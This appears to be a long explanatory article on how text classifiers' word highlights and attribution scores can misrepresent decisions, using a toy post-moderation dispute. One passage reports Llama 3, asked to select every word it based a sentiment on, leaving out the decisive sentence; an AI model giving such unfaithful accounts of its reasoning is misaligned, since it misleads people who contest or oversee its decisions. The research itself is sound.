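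A model that selects words first and decides only from them seems ideal for a dispute. Suppose "at the audition" lowered the toy score by 0.50 instead of 0.10. The full post would then score 0.40 and not be flagged, but a predictor that received only "kill" would score it 0.80 and flag it. The post's author could argue that the model left out the phrase that cleared her, and the mask would seem to prove it. She also wouldn't need a retention test on "kill", because such a model in effect runs one on every text.

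### How developers train the two parts

The design goes back to Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They trained both parts together, using texts with labels but no human marks. Training pushed the selector towards marks that were short, coherent and good enough to replace the full text. Later researchers often write the first two requirements as a penalty, which Liu and colleagues give in this form:

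penalty = λ₁ × |share of words marked − s| + λ₂ × (switches between marked and unmarked)

Here s is the target share, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. With a target of 10%, marking only "kill" gives a penalty of 0.025λ₁ + 2λ₂, because one word in eight is 12.5%, or 2.5 points over the target, and the mask switches on and then off. The penalty doesn't depend on what the words mean, and marking only "I" or only "tomorrow" gives a smaller one because a mark at either end of the post needs only one switch.

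Yes-or-no masks are hard to train because neural networks normally learn through small adjustments, and a word can't be slightly hidden. Lei and colleagues used a trial-and-error method called REINFORCE, which samples masks and makes the successful ones more likely. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced it with the "reparameterization trick", which lets ordinary training signals pass through the random choice of words. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) trained the selector and predictor separately in a method called FRESH. They trained the selector first, chose the words whose attribution scores passed a cut-off, and then trained the predictor on those words.

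Researchers still build on this design and repeat the claim made for it. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes it as ensuring that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". This overstates what the design guarantees. Although the predictor received only the selected words, the selector had processed the whole post, including "at the audition", before choosing them. If the selector has learned to classify posts by itself, it makes the decision before the other words are masked, and the predictor only passes that decision on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two forms of this problem.

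### Labels hidden in the pattern of marks

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example of the first form. The selector marks the first word of every text in one class and the last word of every text in the other, so the predictor only has to check which end of the text is marked. With this code, a selector that classed the audition post as a threat would mark "tomorrow", and the predictor would output "threat" regardless of what the word means.

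Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way that its reader wouldn't expect. The selector could signal the class by the position of the highlighted words, by highlighting commas for one class and full stops for another, or by the number of capital letters in the highlight. It can also treat one class as the default and signal it with a highlight that contains no evidence for any other class.

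A selector can encode a decision in its choice of which word to mark, even if it marks only one. With one mark allowed in an eight-word post, it can send eight different messages, and a threat classifier needs only two. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for selectors and predictors that are trained together. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many input features as classes, and every extra mark adds to the penalty, then the best-scoring solution marks at most one feature. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, a jointly trained method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel can't show which of ten digits somebody wrote, so the selector must have encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

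Liu and colleagues explain how such a code can develop from clean data without anyone planning it. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews, so they don't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector may happen to pass on full stops more often from positive reviews. Among the fragments that reach the predictor, a full stop then indicates a positive review. The predictor learns this, its accuracy rises, and training reinforces the selector's pattern. Liu and colleagues show a positive review in which the selector highlighted only ".", though they admit that they cherry-picked it.

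They also trained a predictor on a randomly chosen tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little sentiment. The first predictor did much worse on reviews held back from training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that predictors easily learn meaningless patterns than that those patterns form a stable code.

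If the highlight on the audition post were a Trojan, neither objection to the flag would work. The author would say, correctly, that "tomorrow" can't justify calling her post a threat. The platform could agree and still keep the flag, because the mark only signaled the selector's decision and the selector's reasons appear nowhere. If she complained instead that the model had ignored some unmarked word, that word might be the one that decided the matter. A retention test wouldn't expose the problem, since "tomorrow" in last position does produce the flag. Deleting "tomorrow" and rerunning both parts of the model would reveal more. The selector would probably mark the new last word, "audition", and the post would still be flagged.

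### Evidence from masks and punctuation

Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden codes in models trained by the three methods. They kept each model's masks, discarded the words, and trained another neural network to predict the model's decisions from the zeros and ones. The table shows the percentage of decisions this network predicted correctly. A dash means they couldn't get the training to work.

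| Dataset | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.22 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.11 | – | 54.23 |
| Elec (electronics reviews) | 50.0 | 60.75 | – | 58.38 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.35 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.33 | 33.45 | – | 38.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.45 | 11.11 |

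On IMDB, the jointly trained model's masks were far more revealing than those from FRESH, as one would expect if joint training encourages codes. But FRESH had the most revealing masks on the last two datasets.

A second experiment predicted each decision from the number of punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted text. On IMDB, the predictions were correct for 57.83% of the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model and 52.46% of FRESH's, compared with 51.22% when the counts came from the full text. Counts from the highlighted text gave more accurate predictions in every comparison, but always by less than seven percentage points.

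Jacovi and Goldberg caution that predicting decisions from the mask doesn't prove that the predictor uses the mask in this way. It shows only that there is no guarantee against it. The mask could predict decisions for other reasons. If unhappy reviewers tend to save their verdict for the end, a selector that works as intended will mark the end of negative reviews more often. A mask also reveals how long the text is. On AG News, the counts from the full text, including its length, predicted 41.39% of decisions, almost the same as the 41.4% predicted from the masks of Lei and colleagues' model. The experiments are a good reason to distrust the guarantee, but they are weak evidence that a particular classifier uses a code.

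### Deciding on one word and passing on another

The second failure Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the dominant selector, is harder to notice than a highlighted comma because its highlights look sensible. They imagine a film review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly classifies it as negative and highlights "disappointed". But in this model, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is, partly because people also write "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

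The selector marks "disappointed" because the developer trained it to imitate human marks, and people avoid citing a country as a reason to call a review negative. It passes "disappointed" to the predictor only when "Iran" has already tipped it towards the negative class, so the word is as good a sign of a negative label as "Iran" would have been. The predictor responds to "disappointed" as an ordinary negative word and has no code to decipher.

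The reviewer would probably object that mild disappointment about a film's length doesn't make a review negative. This selected-word objection is fair, but it's about the wrong word. A developer who accepted it might reduce the weight of "disappointed" and leave the prejudice about "Iran" in place. The omitted-word objection fits no better, because the model wrongly used "Iran" rather than ignoring it, and the highlight gives the reviewer no reason to suspect that.

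The possibility of a dominant selector is also why we couldn't tell from the highlight "nice" whether the book holder's sturdiness mattered. The mask shows that "sturdy" never reached the predictor, but the selector may have classified the review as positive because of that word and then sent the predictor "nice" as a word likely to produce the same decision. To find out, somebody would have to delete "sturdy" and the adjacent "strong", rerun the selector and the predictor, and compare the decisions, as they would for a model that doesn't select words first.

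The models in these two examples are invented, but Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found something similar in a real language model. They gave Llama 3 short reviews, asked for the sentiment about the film, and told it to select every word on which it had based its choice. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." it selected only "hollow". When they changed the ending to "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", it selected only "resplendent". The second sentence had determined which adjective counted, but in over 70% of cases the model selected the adjective about the film and left that sentence out. A person who complained that the model had ignored her correction would have been wrong. The result shows that a highlight can omit a decisive phrase even when the instructions ask for it, but not how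 often select-then-predict models do this, because the reviews all followed two templates and Llama 3 has no separate predictor.

### The cost in accuracy

Select-then-predict models also tend to make more mistakes than models of the same architecture that read the full text. In Jacovi and Goldberg's comparison, the number of errors on IMDB rose by 22.23% for Lei and colleagues' method, 12.63% for Bastings and colleagues' and 14.66% for FRESH. These increases are relative, so if the full-text model misclassified 100 of 1,000 reviews, a 22% rise would mean about 122 errors. Across nine datasets, the smallest increase was zero and the largest was 199.02%, for Bastings and colleagues' method on AG News. Architectures varied between experiments, so the figures don't show which method is best.

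Some of these extra errors may be easy to contest. If a selector withholds "at the audition" and the predictor flags what remains, the author can see from the highlight that the predictor missed those words, and can say so in the complaint. But a platform that adopts this design makes more wrong decisions in exchange for better explanations, which is a bad trade-off if the highlight may still conceal the reason for the decision.

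### Repairs, and the objection each one restores

One group of repairs is meant to stop the predictor from learning a code. In REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random subsets of the input, keeping each feature with a probability of one half, so the selector's habits can't influence what it learns. They check other methods with EVAL-X, a separate model also trained on random subsets, which predicts the label from the features a selector chose. L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from the single pixels it had chosen, but EVAL-X reached only 11.4% from the same pixels, about what guessing among ten digits would give. With REAL-X, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. The separate training on random subsets matters because, as *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out, an evaluator trained on the highlighted inputs themselves can learn the code too, and then give the highlights a high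 score.

Two other repairs were designed for text. *FR* (2022) makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, the component that turns words into numbers. Liu and colleagues credit it with the largest improvement among the earlier attempts. Their own method adds an attacker, which looks for fragments that make the predictor choose the wrong class. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review and get the answer "positive". Training then teaches the predictor to treat that fragment as uninformative and, in a two-class task, give a 50:50 answer. Liu and colleagues report significantly better results than recent select-then-predict methods on six text datasets.

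When these repairs work, they restore the selected-word objection. If a repaired predictor flags a post on "kill" alone, it is responding to the word and not to the position of the mark, so the post's author can reasonably argue about what the word justifies. The repairs do much less about a dominant selector. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately built highlights that encoded a label by choosing words much more common in texts with that label. On film reviews, EVAL-X failed to expose the encoding because it recovered the label from ten-word highlights with up to 83.7% accuracy. This is close to the "disappointed" case, where the marked word is real evidence but the reason for choosing it stays hidden.

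The omitted-word objection requires some control over the words left unmarked. Yu and colleagues add a third component that tries to predict the label from those words alone, and they train the selector to make this component fail while the main predictor succeeds. If "Iran" is a strong sign of a negative review, leaving it unmarked helps the third component, so training pushes the selector to mark it.

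They tested this on beer reviews, using sentences about the beer's appearance. A model that read everything was right 87.1% of the time. One version of their selector received the label predicted from the full text as an extra input, which makes a code very easy to develop. Its marked words gave 87.0% accuracy, but the unmarked words gave 85.8%, so the highlights had missed most of the evidence. With the third component in training, the marked words gave 85.3% and the unmarked words 73.6%. Human readers who saw only the unmarked words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' design. A score of 50% would mean that nothing useful remained. An omitted-word objection is therefore safer against this model, since an unmarked word is less likely to have mattered, but plenty of evidence still goes unmarked.

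Puli and colleagues offer a definition that covers both Trojan explanations and dominant selectors. A highlight can reveal the label through the marked words and also through the fact that the selector chose them. It is *encoding* if the choice adds information:

y is not independent of E_v, given x_v = a

Here y is the label, v is the set of marked positions, a is the words in those positions, and E_v is 1 if the selector chose exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The condition must hold for highlights that occur with positive probability. Suppose 20% of posts with "kill" as their third word are threats, but 90% are threats when the selector marks that word and nothing else. The difference must come from words that the selector read and the highlight leaves out. In a dispute, y should be the model's decision, not the correct label. Puli and colleagues note that the definition works for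 either.

A non-encoding highlight contains every informative word that influenced the selection, as the omitted-word objection requires. But a selector that always marks the first word also encodes nothing, so a useful highlight must predict the decision well too. Puli and colleagues measure both with a score called STRIPE-X, which is the EVAL-X score minus a heavy penalty for encoding. When two classes are equally common, a score below −0.69 indicates encoding, and Llama 3's selections scored −2.78. REAL-X also scored below −0.69 when it could select only one input. In a test with pictures of cats and dogs, where a coloured patch determined which of two pictures counted, it marked the right picture and left out the colour every time. Platforms that show one or two words per decision will probably have the same problem.

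STRIPE-X relies on other models to estimate these probabilities, and their errors can distort the score. The score is also an average over many texts, so a good one can't rule out a problem with the highlight on one flagged post. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) concludes that no existing method appears to meet the conditions for ruling out hidden information about the label or the unselected words. Jacovi and Goldberg think a selector could act as a true summariser if it had no access to the predictor's task, but they knew of no model built that way. They instead propose having the model decide from the full text before any words are selected.

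## Testing a highlight against the decision on the full text

If the model decides before the selector chooses anything, the selector can't influence the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call this procedure predict-select-verify. The notation is the same as before, with h for the mask.

1. Predict: the predictor reads the full text and decides, ŷ = m_p(x).
2. Select: the selector proposes a mask h.
3. Verify: the predictor runs again on the marked words alone, and the highlight is accepted only if m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ.

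The check is a retention test with a pass mark. If the selector selects "kill" for the audition post, the second run gives 0.80, the same as the full text, so the platform can show that word. If it selects "tomorrow", the second run gives 0.20 and the highlight fails.

The procedure doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model makes its decision before the selector runs. It also leaves little room for the selector to encode the decision in its choice of words. Jacovi and Goldberg train their predictor on full texts and on texts with random words masked, so it can't learn from the masks that a mark at the end of a post means "threat".

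### What a pass guarantees

A highlight that passes supports the decision and is enough to produce it. The author of the audition post can therefore say that "kill" alone gets a post flagged, without running the retention test herself. This gives her a solid basis for the selected-word objection.

The test doesn't strengthen the objection that a highlight omits a word, because an incomplete highlight can still pass. In the toy case, every selection that includes "kill" passes. An eight-word post has 128 such selections, including "kill" alone, "kill tomorrow" and the whole post. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that a highlight that passes is complete.

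A pass also doesn't show that the marked words drove the decision on the full text. Suppose a classifier flags any post that contains both "I will" and "tomorrow", and also flags any fragment of one or two words that contains "kill". It flags the audition post under the first rule, but "kill" passes the check because the classifier flags that word alone under the second. If "kill" were deleted from the full post, the classifier would still flag the post, which would show that the word hadn't driven the decision.

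For the same reason, I think Jacovi and Goldberg overstate their case when they call dominant selectors impossible under this procedure. The selector can no longer cause the decision, but its highlight can still misrepresent how the model reached it. In the film review, "disappointed" would pass if the model gave a negative result from that word alone, even if "Iran" had determined the decision on the full text.

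### Odd words that pass

Many selections can pass the check, but some explain very little. Jacovi and Goldberg mention "nice" in the book-holder review, which would be trivial evidence for a positive label even if the word passed. Other words that pass look like nonsense.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method called input reduction in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the word that mattered least to the model's confidence, as long as the prediction stayed the same. One of their models, which answered questions about a paragraph, gave the right answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When they cut the question to "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

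Feng and colleagues shortened questions about paragraphs, questions about pictures, and the second sentence in pairs that might agree or conflict. The shortened texts averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People's accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%, while the model's answers were by design unchanged. In these tasks the model still had the whole paragraph, picture or first sentence, so a leftover word like "did" wasn't all it had to go on. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model reads only one text.

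"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" attributes the problem to overconfidence. Training had never taught the models to be unsure about fragments, so they gave confident answers to texts that don't support any answer. A model with a different design made the same prediction on reduced sentence pairs 81.3% of the time, so the problem wasn't confined to one network.

It helped when Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced texts, and accuracy on normal texts barely changed. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.27 words to 4.97. People's score on these questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6, still well short of the 80.6 they got with the full questions. Jacovi and Goldberg's predictor is also better prepared for fragments, because it uses BERT, which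 learned by filling in masked words, and then trains on masked texts too. However, Jacovi and Goldberg don't measure how often odd words still pass.

An odd word that passes the test reveals something about the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg count input reduction as a successful use of highlights for debugging. Such a word is less useful in a dispute. If a platform showed someone the word "did", she could fairly object that it doesn't justify the decision. The platform could reply that the model had processed her whole text and that "did" was only one of many selections that passed.

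### Letting the user choose the words

Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the explanation contrastive, to show why the model chose one class rather than a named alternative. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank rather than not drinking, but not why he drank water rather than tea. A contrastive highlight likewise depends on the alternative, which philosophers call the foil.

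As a way of settling a dispute, the procedure works like this:

1. The user sees the decision, c, and names the class she expected, ĉ.
2. She picks the words, h, that she believes support ĉ.
3. Somebody runs the model on those words alone. If the result isn't ĉ, the model doesn't treat her words as sufficient evidence for ĉ, and she can object to that.
4. If the result is ĉ, a search finds the smallest addition to her words that brings back c.

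The result of the search is

h_c = the smallest mask that contains h, marks at least one more word, and gives m_p(h_c ⊙ x) = c

An answer always exists, because adding back every word restores the full text and with it the original decision.

The author of the audition post expected "no threat" and picks "at the audition".

| Words the classifier receives | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "at the audition" | 0.00 | no threat |
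| "at the audition" and "tomorrow" | 0.10 | no threat |
| "at the audition" and "kill" | 0.70 | threat |
| The full post | 0.80 | threat |

The classifier gives the expected class for her words, and adding only "kill" reverses it, so the dispute is now about "kill". She can no longer say that the classifier treated the audition as a threat, but she can ask why one verb should outweigh the phrase that explains it.

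Two passages in the published article conflict with this order. Step 3 starts the search when the model does *not* give the expected class, and the paragraph on disputes lets the user object when the result differs from c, whereas the formal definition requires it to differ from ĉ. Jacovi and Goldberg's preprint has the same wording. The protocol above follows the formal definition, which also matches their automatic procedure and worked examples. Under the published dispute rule, the author could claim that the classifier misread "at the audition" because it had returned "no threat" for that phrase.

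Her success in step 3 is also weaker evidence than it seems. An empty post scores 0.10, so the toy classifier returns "no threat" unless something raises the score. "Tomorrow" alone scores 0.20 and would pass as evidence of no threat, even though it counts against her. A fairer test would also compare her words with an empty text. Her phrase lowers the score from 0.10 to 0.00, so it helped her slightly.

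If the model fails step 3, the user has a much better case. Suppose another classifier gave the phrase "at the audition" alone a score of 0.60. The user could then show that the classifier treats an ordinary phrase about a performance as a threat. In all of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, the model gives the expected class for the chosen words, so none of them shows this kind of failure.

### The Siemens story and the cost of searching

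The story about faulty Siemens phones comes from the automatic version of the procedure, which replaces the user's choice with the longest highlight that gives the expected class. That highlight was the body of the story, and the search ended in a three-way tie between single words from the headline.

Ties like this matter in a dispute. If the procedure had returned only "Users", a complainant might have persuaded everyone that this word has nothing to do with technology, and the platform could still have pointed to "Siemens". She therefore needs to see every smallest addition. She should also choose the starting words herself where she can, because the automatic version doesn't test whether the model responds properly to the words she thinks matter. Jacovi and Goldberg consider the manual version more useful and informative, and offer the automatic one to save effort.

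They find the smallest addition by brute force. The audition post has five words outside the author's phrase, so there are 31 possible additions, and trying single words first finds "kill" in at most five runs. In a 100-word text with three words chosen, there are 97 single words to try, then 4,656 pairs, then 147,440 sets of three. The search takes few runs if one word reverses the result, but quickly becomes impractical if the decision depends on many words together. It also works only if the platform will run the classifier on words the user picks, which she may have no right to demand.

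The published examples are all news stories that the model had misclassified. The researchers chose the words in the manual examples and did not run a user study. We therefore don't know whether people with a real complaint could pick suitable words or would accept the answer.

One later study, *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023), does cover the first part of the task. People marked words in 100 short biographies of medical workers. In one version they had to explain why the person was, for example, a surgeon, and in the other why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked four words on average when an alternative was named and eight when it wasn't. For one surgeon, they dropped "medical degree", which fits a physician equally well. But agreement between the two versions was about as high as agreement between people doing the same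 version, so the shorter lists contained largely the same words.

Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively, which weakens the psychological case for the procedure but not its value in a dispute. They also found that when a model had only two classes, its contrastive and ordinary attribution scores picked out almost exactly the same words, because the calculation already included the only possible alternative. Naming "no threat" as the alternative therefore adds nothing for the audition post. The procedure helps because the post's author chooses which words to test.

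### Editing the text instead of masking it

Masking can only remove words. Other methods rewrite the text until the model gives the other class, so they can also show that something missing from the text would have changed the decision. A highlight can't show this because it only marks words already in the text. For example, if "joking" contributed −0.40, as it did in the earlier example, adding it to the audition post would lower the score to 0.40 and remove the flag.

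Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, automate such edits. They first train a language model to fill gaps in a text to suit a given class. Their method, MiCE, then blanks out the words that most influence the classifier, has the language model fill the gaps for the desired class, and searches for the smallest share of blanks that changes the classifier's decision. On film reviews, it changed the decision every time by editing about 17% of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded 91.5% of the time by editing about 33% of the words.

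The classifier labelled an enthusiastic film review positive. When MiCE changed the rating at the end from 7/10 to 4/10 and left the praise alone, the label became negative. Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 reviews that needed only tiny edits to change the label, and found that MiCE replaced numerical ratings more often than their frequency would predict. Someone whose review was mislabelled could cite these results to argue that the classifier gives too much weight to the score and too little to the rest of the review.

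The edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough. They also aren't unique. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those of people who had changed the same 76 reviews to reverse their meaning. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the people had changed. MiCE took about 15 seconds to edit a review of about 230 words and word fragments, which is slow for a busy platform but fast enough for a single dispute.

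In *Let the CAT out of the bag*, Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2022) present CAT, a method that edits a text to change its classification and reports which topics the edit added or removed. A classifier had put the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" under science and technology. CAT replaced "file" with "tax", which changed the class to business, and reported that the edit added the topics entertainment and politics and removed cryptography. Those topics come from separate classifiers, so they describe how the text changed and are not evidence of how the original classifier works. CAT also chooses the new class itself, so it is a poor fit for a user who wants to name the class she expected.

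Chemmengath and colleagues ran user studies with 75 participants in total, who found it easier to predict the classifier's output from CAT's explanations than from those of MiCE and another editing method. But predicting an output is a different task from challenging one. An edited text suits recourse because it is a version that would have received the other decision. A writer who complains still has to argue that her original text deserved that decision.

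### Proving that a set of words is enough

All these methods test particular texts. *Hard to Explain* defines a sufficient reason as a part of the input that guarantees the result whatever the rest contains. This definition is usually too strict for neural networks that read text, because some combination of other words will nearly always change the result, so only the whole text is sure to be sufficient.

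La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, limit the changes instead. They call a set of words E a robust explanation if

M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ that keeps the words in E and changes the others within set limits

Here M is the model and x is the original text. A neural network reads each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar effects on the task tend to lie close together. To set the limits for each word outside E, La Malfa and colleagues take its nearest neighbours, often 15 or 25, and draw the smallest box that contains their numbers. A verification program then either proves that no combination of points from these boxes changes the decision or returns a counterexample. The researchers look for the shortest set E that passes this test.

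In the toy case, suppose "joking" is a permitted replacement for "tomorrow". The score can then fall to 0.30 even with "kill" fixed, so "kill" alone isn't provably enough to get the post flagged. If replacing the remaining words can't lower the score much, fixing both "kill" and "tomorrow" is enough. Requiring proof makes the highlight longer, but it lets the platform say that these two words get this post flagged under every permitted change to the rest, though not that they would get every post containing them flagged.

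A proof can find problems that sampling misses. Anchors, a popular explanation method, samples many random variations of a text and looks for words that keep the decision the same in nearly all of them. La Malfa and colleagues ran it on one type of network that classified film-review sentences. The decision held in 99.6% of variations on average, but only 12.5% of the highlights were provably enough to guarantee it. With another type of network, none were. The comparison is harsh, since Anchors wasn't designed to give such proofs and the boxes include points that correspond to no real word. For a complaint about one post, a result that holds in 99.6% of realistic variations is probably good enough.

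The same tools can test whether a decision depends on words that shouldn't matter, by varying only those words and keeping the rest of the text fixed. If a permitted change alters the decision, La Malfa and colleagues call the decision biased. They found this bias with names in film reviews, including one that mentioned Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor. In a model that reads the full text, the test could also reveal a reliance on "Iran" when the highlight shows only "disappointed", if the permitted replacements include a place such as Hawaii.

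Such proofs take a lot of computation. One of the two search methods takes exponentially longer in the worst case as the text grows, and the other often failed to finish until La Malfa and colleagues added a routine that looks for counterexamples first. They tested 40 texts of at most 100 words, on small networks much simpler than BERT. The verification programs also need the network's internal weights, so someone whose post was flagged couldn't run them without the platform's help. A counterexample is far easier to check. If it consists of real words, anyone who can submit a text to the classifier can confirm it with a single run.

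## Attribution scores for models that read the whole text

Most deployed classifiers read the whole text and have no selector, so their attribution scores come from post-hoc methods, which developers run on the finished model. In the toy classifier that flagged the audition post, "kill" adds 0.70 to the score whatever the other words are, so any sensible method would give it a score of about 0.70. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, and each method handles that dependence differently.

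### How the main methods score a word

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) uses leave-one-out, which applies the deletion test to each word in turn and takes the drop in the model's confidence as that word's score. This requires running the model once on the full text and once per word, but no access to the model's internals. It also works for a language model prompted to classify texts, if the person running it can see the probability of each label.

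As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it, LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random combination of words removed. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on these copies, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in that model. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same text can give different scores.

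Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. Imagine building the text from nothing by adding its words one at a time, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment when that word arrives:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and wᵢ) − v(S)]

Here wᵢ is the word, S is the set of words already in place and v is the model's output for a set of words. The values always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. An eight-word post has 256 subsets of words, few enough to run the model on all of them, but a 30-word text has over a billion. KernelSHAP, a common program for calculating these values, therefore estimates them from a sample of the subsets.

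In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) used at most 512 versions of each text. This took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds on fast models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options, about 15 seconds on a general language model that answered with a single token, and 4 to 41 minutes when the same model had to write out its answer.

Gradient methods look inside the network and calculate how quickly the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular version, averages this rate along a straight path from a blank text to the real one:

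score(wᵢ) = (eᵢ − e′ᵢ) · (average gradient along the path)

where eᵢ is the list of numbers for the word and e′ᵢ is the list for a blank. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and shares it out backwards through the network until each word has a portion. An outsider can't run either without the network's weights, whereas she could calculate leave-one-out scores herself if the platform let her submit texts.

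Attention scores are the network's attention weights. A large network has many sets of weights, each from a different attention head, so someone has to choose which set to display. The weights show how strongly that head drew on each word, but they don't measure how the output would change if the word were removed.

### Two words that each suffice

Suppose someone posts "I will kill it tomorrow, I will slay", and a different toy classifier flags it. Either "kill" or "slay" is enough for the flag, having both adds nothing, and the other words have no effect.

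| Words present | Threat score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| "kill" only | 0.90 |
| "slay" only | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Leave-one-out gives each word 0.90 − 0.90 = 0. For the Shapley values, only the order in which these two words are added matters. Adding "kill" raises the score by 0.80 if it is added before "slay" and by 0 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. "Slay" gets the same value. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the scores of the flagged post and an empty one.

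LIME's result depends on its weights. If all four versions in the table count equally, each word gets 0.40. With weights of 1 for the full post, 0.5 for each version missing one word, and 0.1 for the version missing both, the best-fitting line gives each word 0.16. LIME still detects the redundancy, but weakly, because the only version that shows the effect of these words differs most from the original and so has the lowest weight.

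Gradient methods disagree in a similar way. Let a and b run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present), and let the score be 0.10 + 0.80(a + b − ab), which matches the table when a and b are each 0 or 1. The score is flat at the full post, so the plain gradient is 0 for both words. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the blank text to the full post and gives each word 0.40. Software approximates this average in steps, and a simple ten-step sum would give 0.36.

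These results are all correct. Leave-one-out measures what a word adds to the rest of the post. A Shapley value measures a word's share of the total by averaging what it adds over every order in which the words could be added. The post's author most needs to know what would happen to the flag if she won her argument about a word, and she can't learn that from either figure alone.

Compare a classifier that flags the post only when both words are present:

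| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.80 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score after deleting "kill" alone | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The Shapley values are identical for the two classifiers, but discounting "kill" removes the flag only for the second. If the author persuades the platform that "kill it" means performing well, the first classifier still flags the post because of "slay", so she has to get both words discounted together.

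The leave-one-out scores could mislead her in the opposite direction. If she sees a 0 next to "kill", she may conclude that the word didn't affect the decision and drop a good complaint about how the classifier handles slang.

A pairwise calculation distinguishes the two cases. It starts with the score when both words are present, subtracts the score with each word alone, and adds back the score with neither. The result is −0.80 when either word is enough and +0.80 when the classifier needs both. The author can treat a negative result as a warning that the words can replace each other.

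Delaunay tested this on real models by planting a reason for the decision, instructing each model to class a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained a code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". When either of two code words was enough, deleting one left the probability of an emergency classification between 0.97 and 0.999. Leave-one-out ranked the code words in its top two places 71.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for LIME and 100% for KernelSHAP. With three interchangeable code words, the figures were 64.3% for leave-one-out, 57.1% for LIME and 100% for KernelSHAP. When the model needed both of two words, leave-one-out also found them every time.

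The unit of the scores also matters, because a large loss of evidence may barely change a probability that is near 1. In an example of Delaunay's, removing one of two warning signs lowers the evidence from +4.5 to +2.8 in log-odds, the unit that logistic regression adds up before converting the sum to a probability. The probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. When three code words could each trigger the decision, pairwise calculations in log-odds identified the full "either is enough" pattern in 89.3% of cases, compared with 57.1% for calculations in probabilities. These figures come from 28 evaluations of small models that had followed artificial rules, so the exact percentages matter less than the advantage of log-odds, which the arithmetic of the toy example predicts.

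### Evidence on whether the scores are faithful

ERASER, the 2019 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, helped make the deletion and retention tests a common way to evaluate attribution scores. Delaunay still used them in 2026, on a small model that classified sentence pairs. Averaged over several deletion sizes, deleting the highest-ranked words lowered the model's confidence by 0.663 for LIME, 0.658 for KernelSHAP and 0.591 for leave-one-out. Deleting randomly ranked words lowered it by 0.195, so all three methods found words that mattered to the model.

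The usual objection to deleting words is that the output may change only because a text with missing words is odd. In Delaunay's experiment, replacing words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them reduced the drop for KernelSHAP's words from 0.658 to 0.584, but increased the drop for random words from 0.195 to 0.297. The increase would be expected if the symbol itself affected the output, making random words look more important than they were. KernelSHAP still beat the random ranking, but by 0.29 instead of 0.46.

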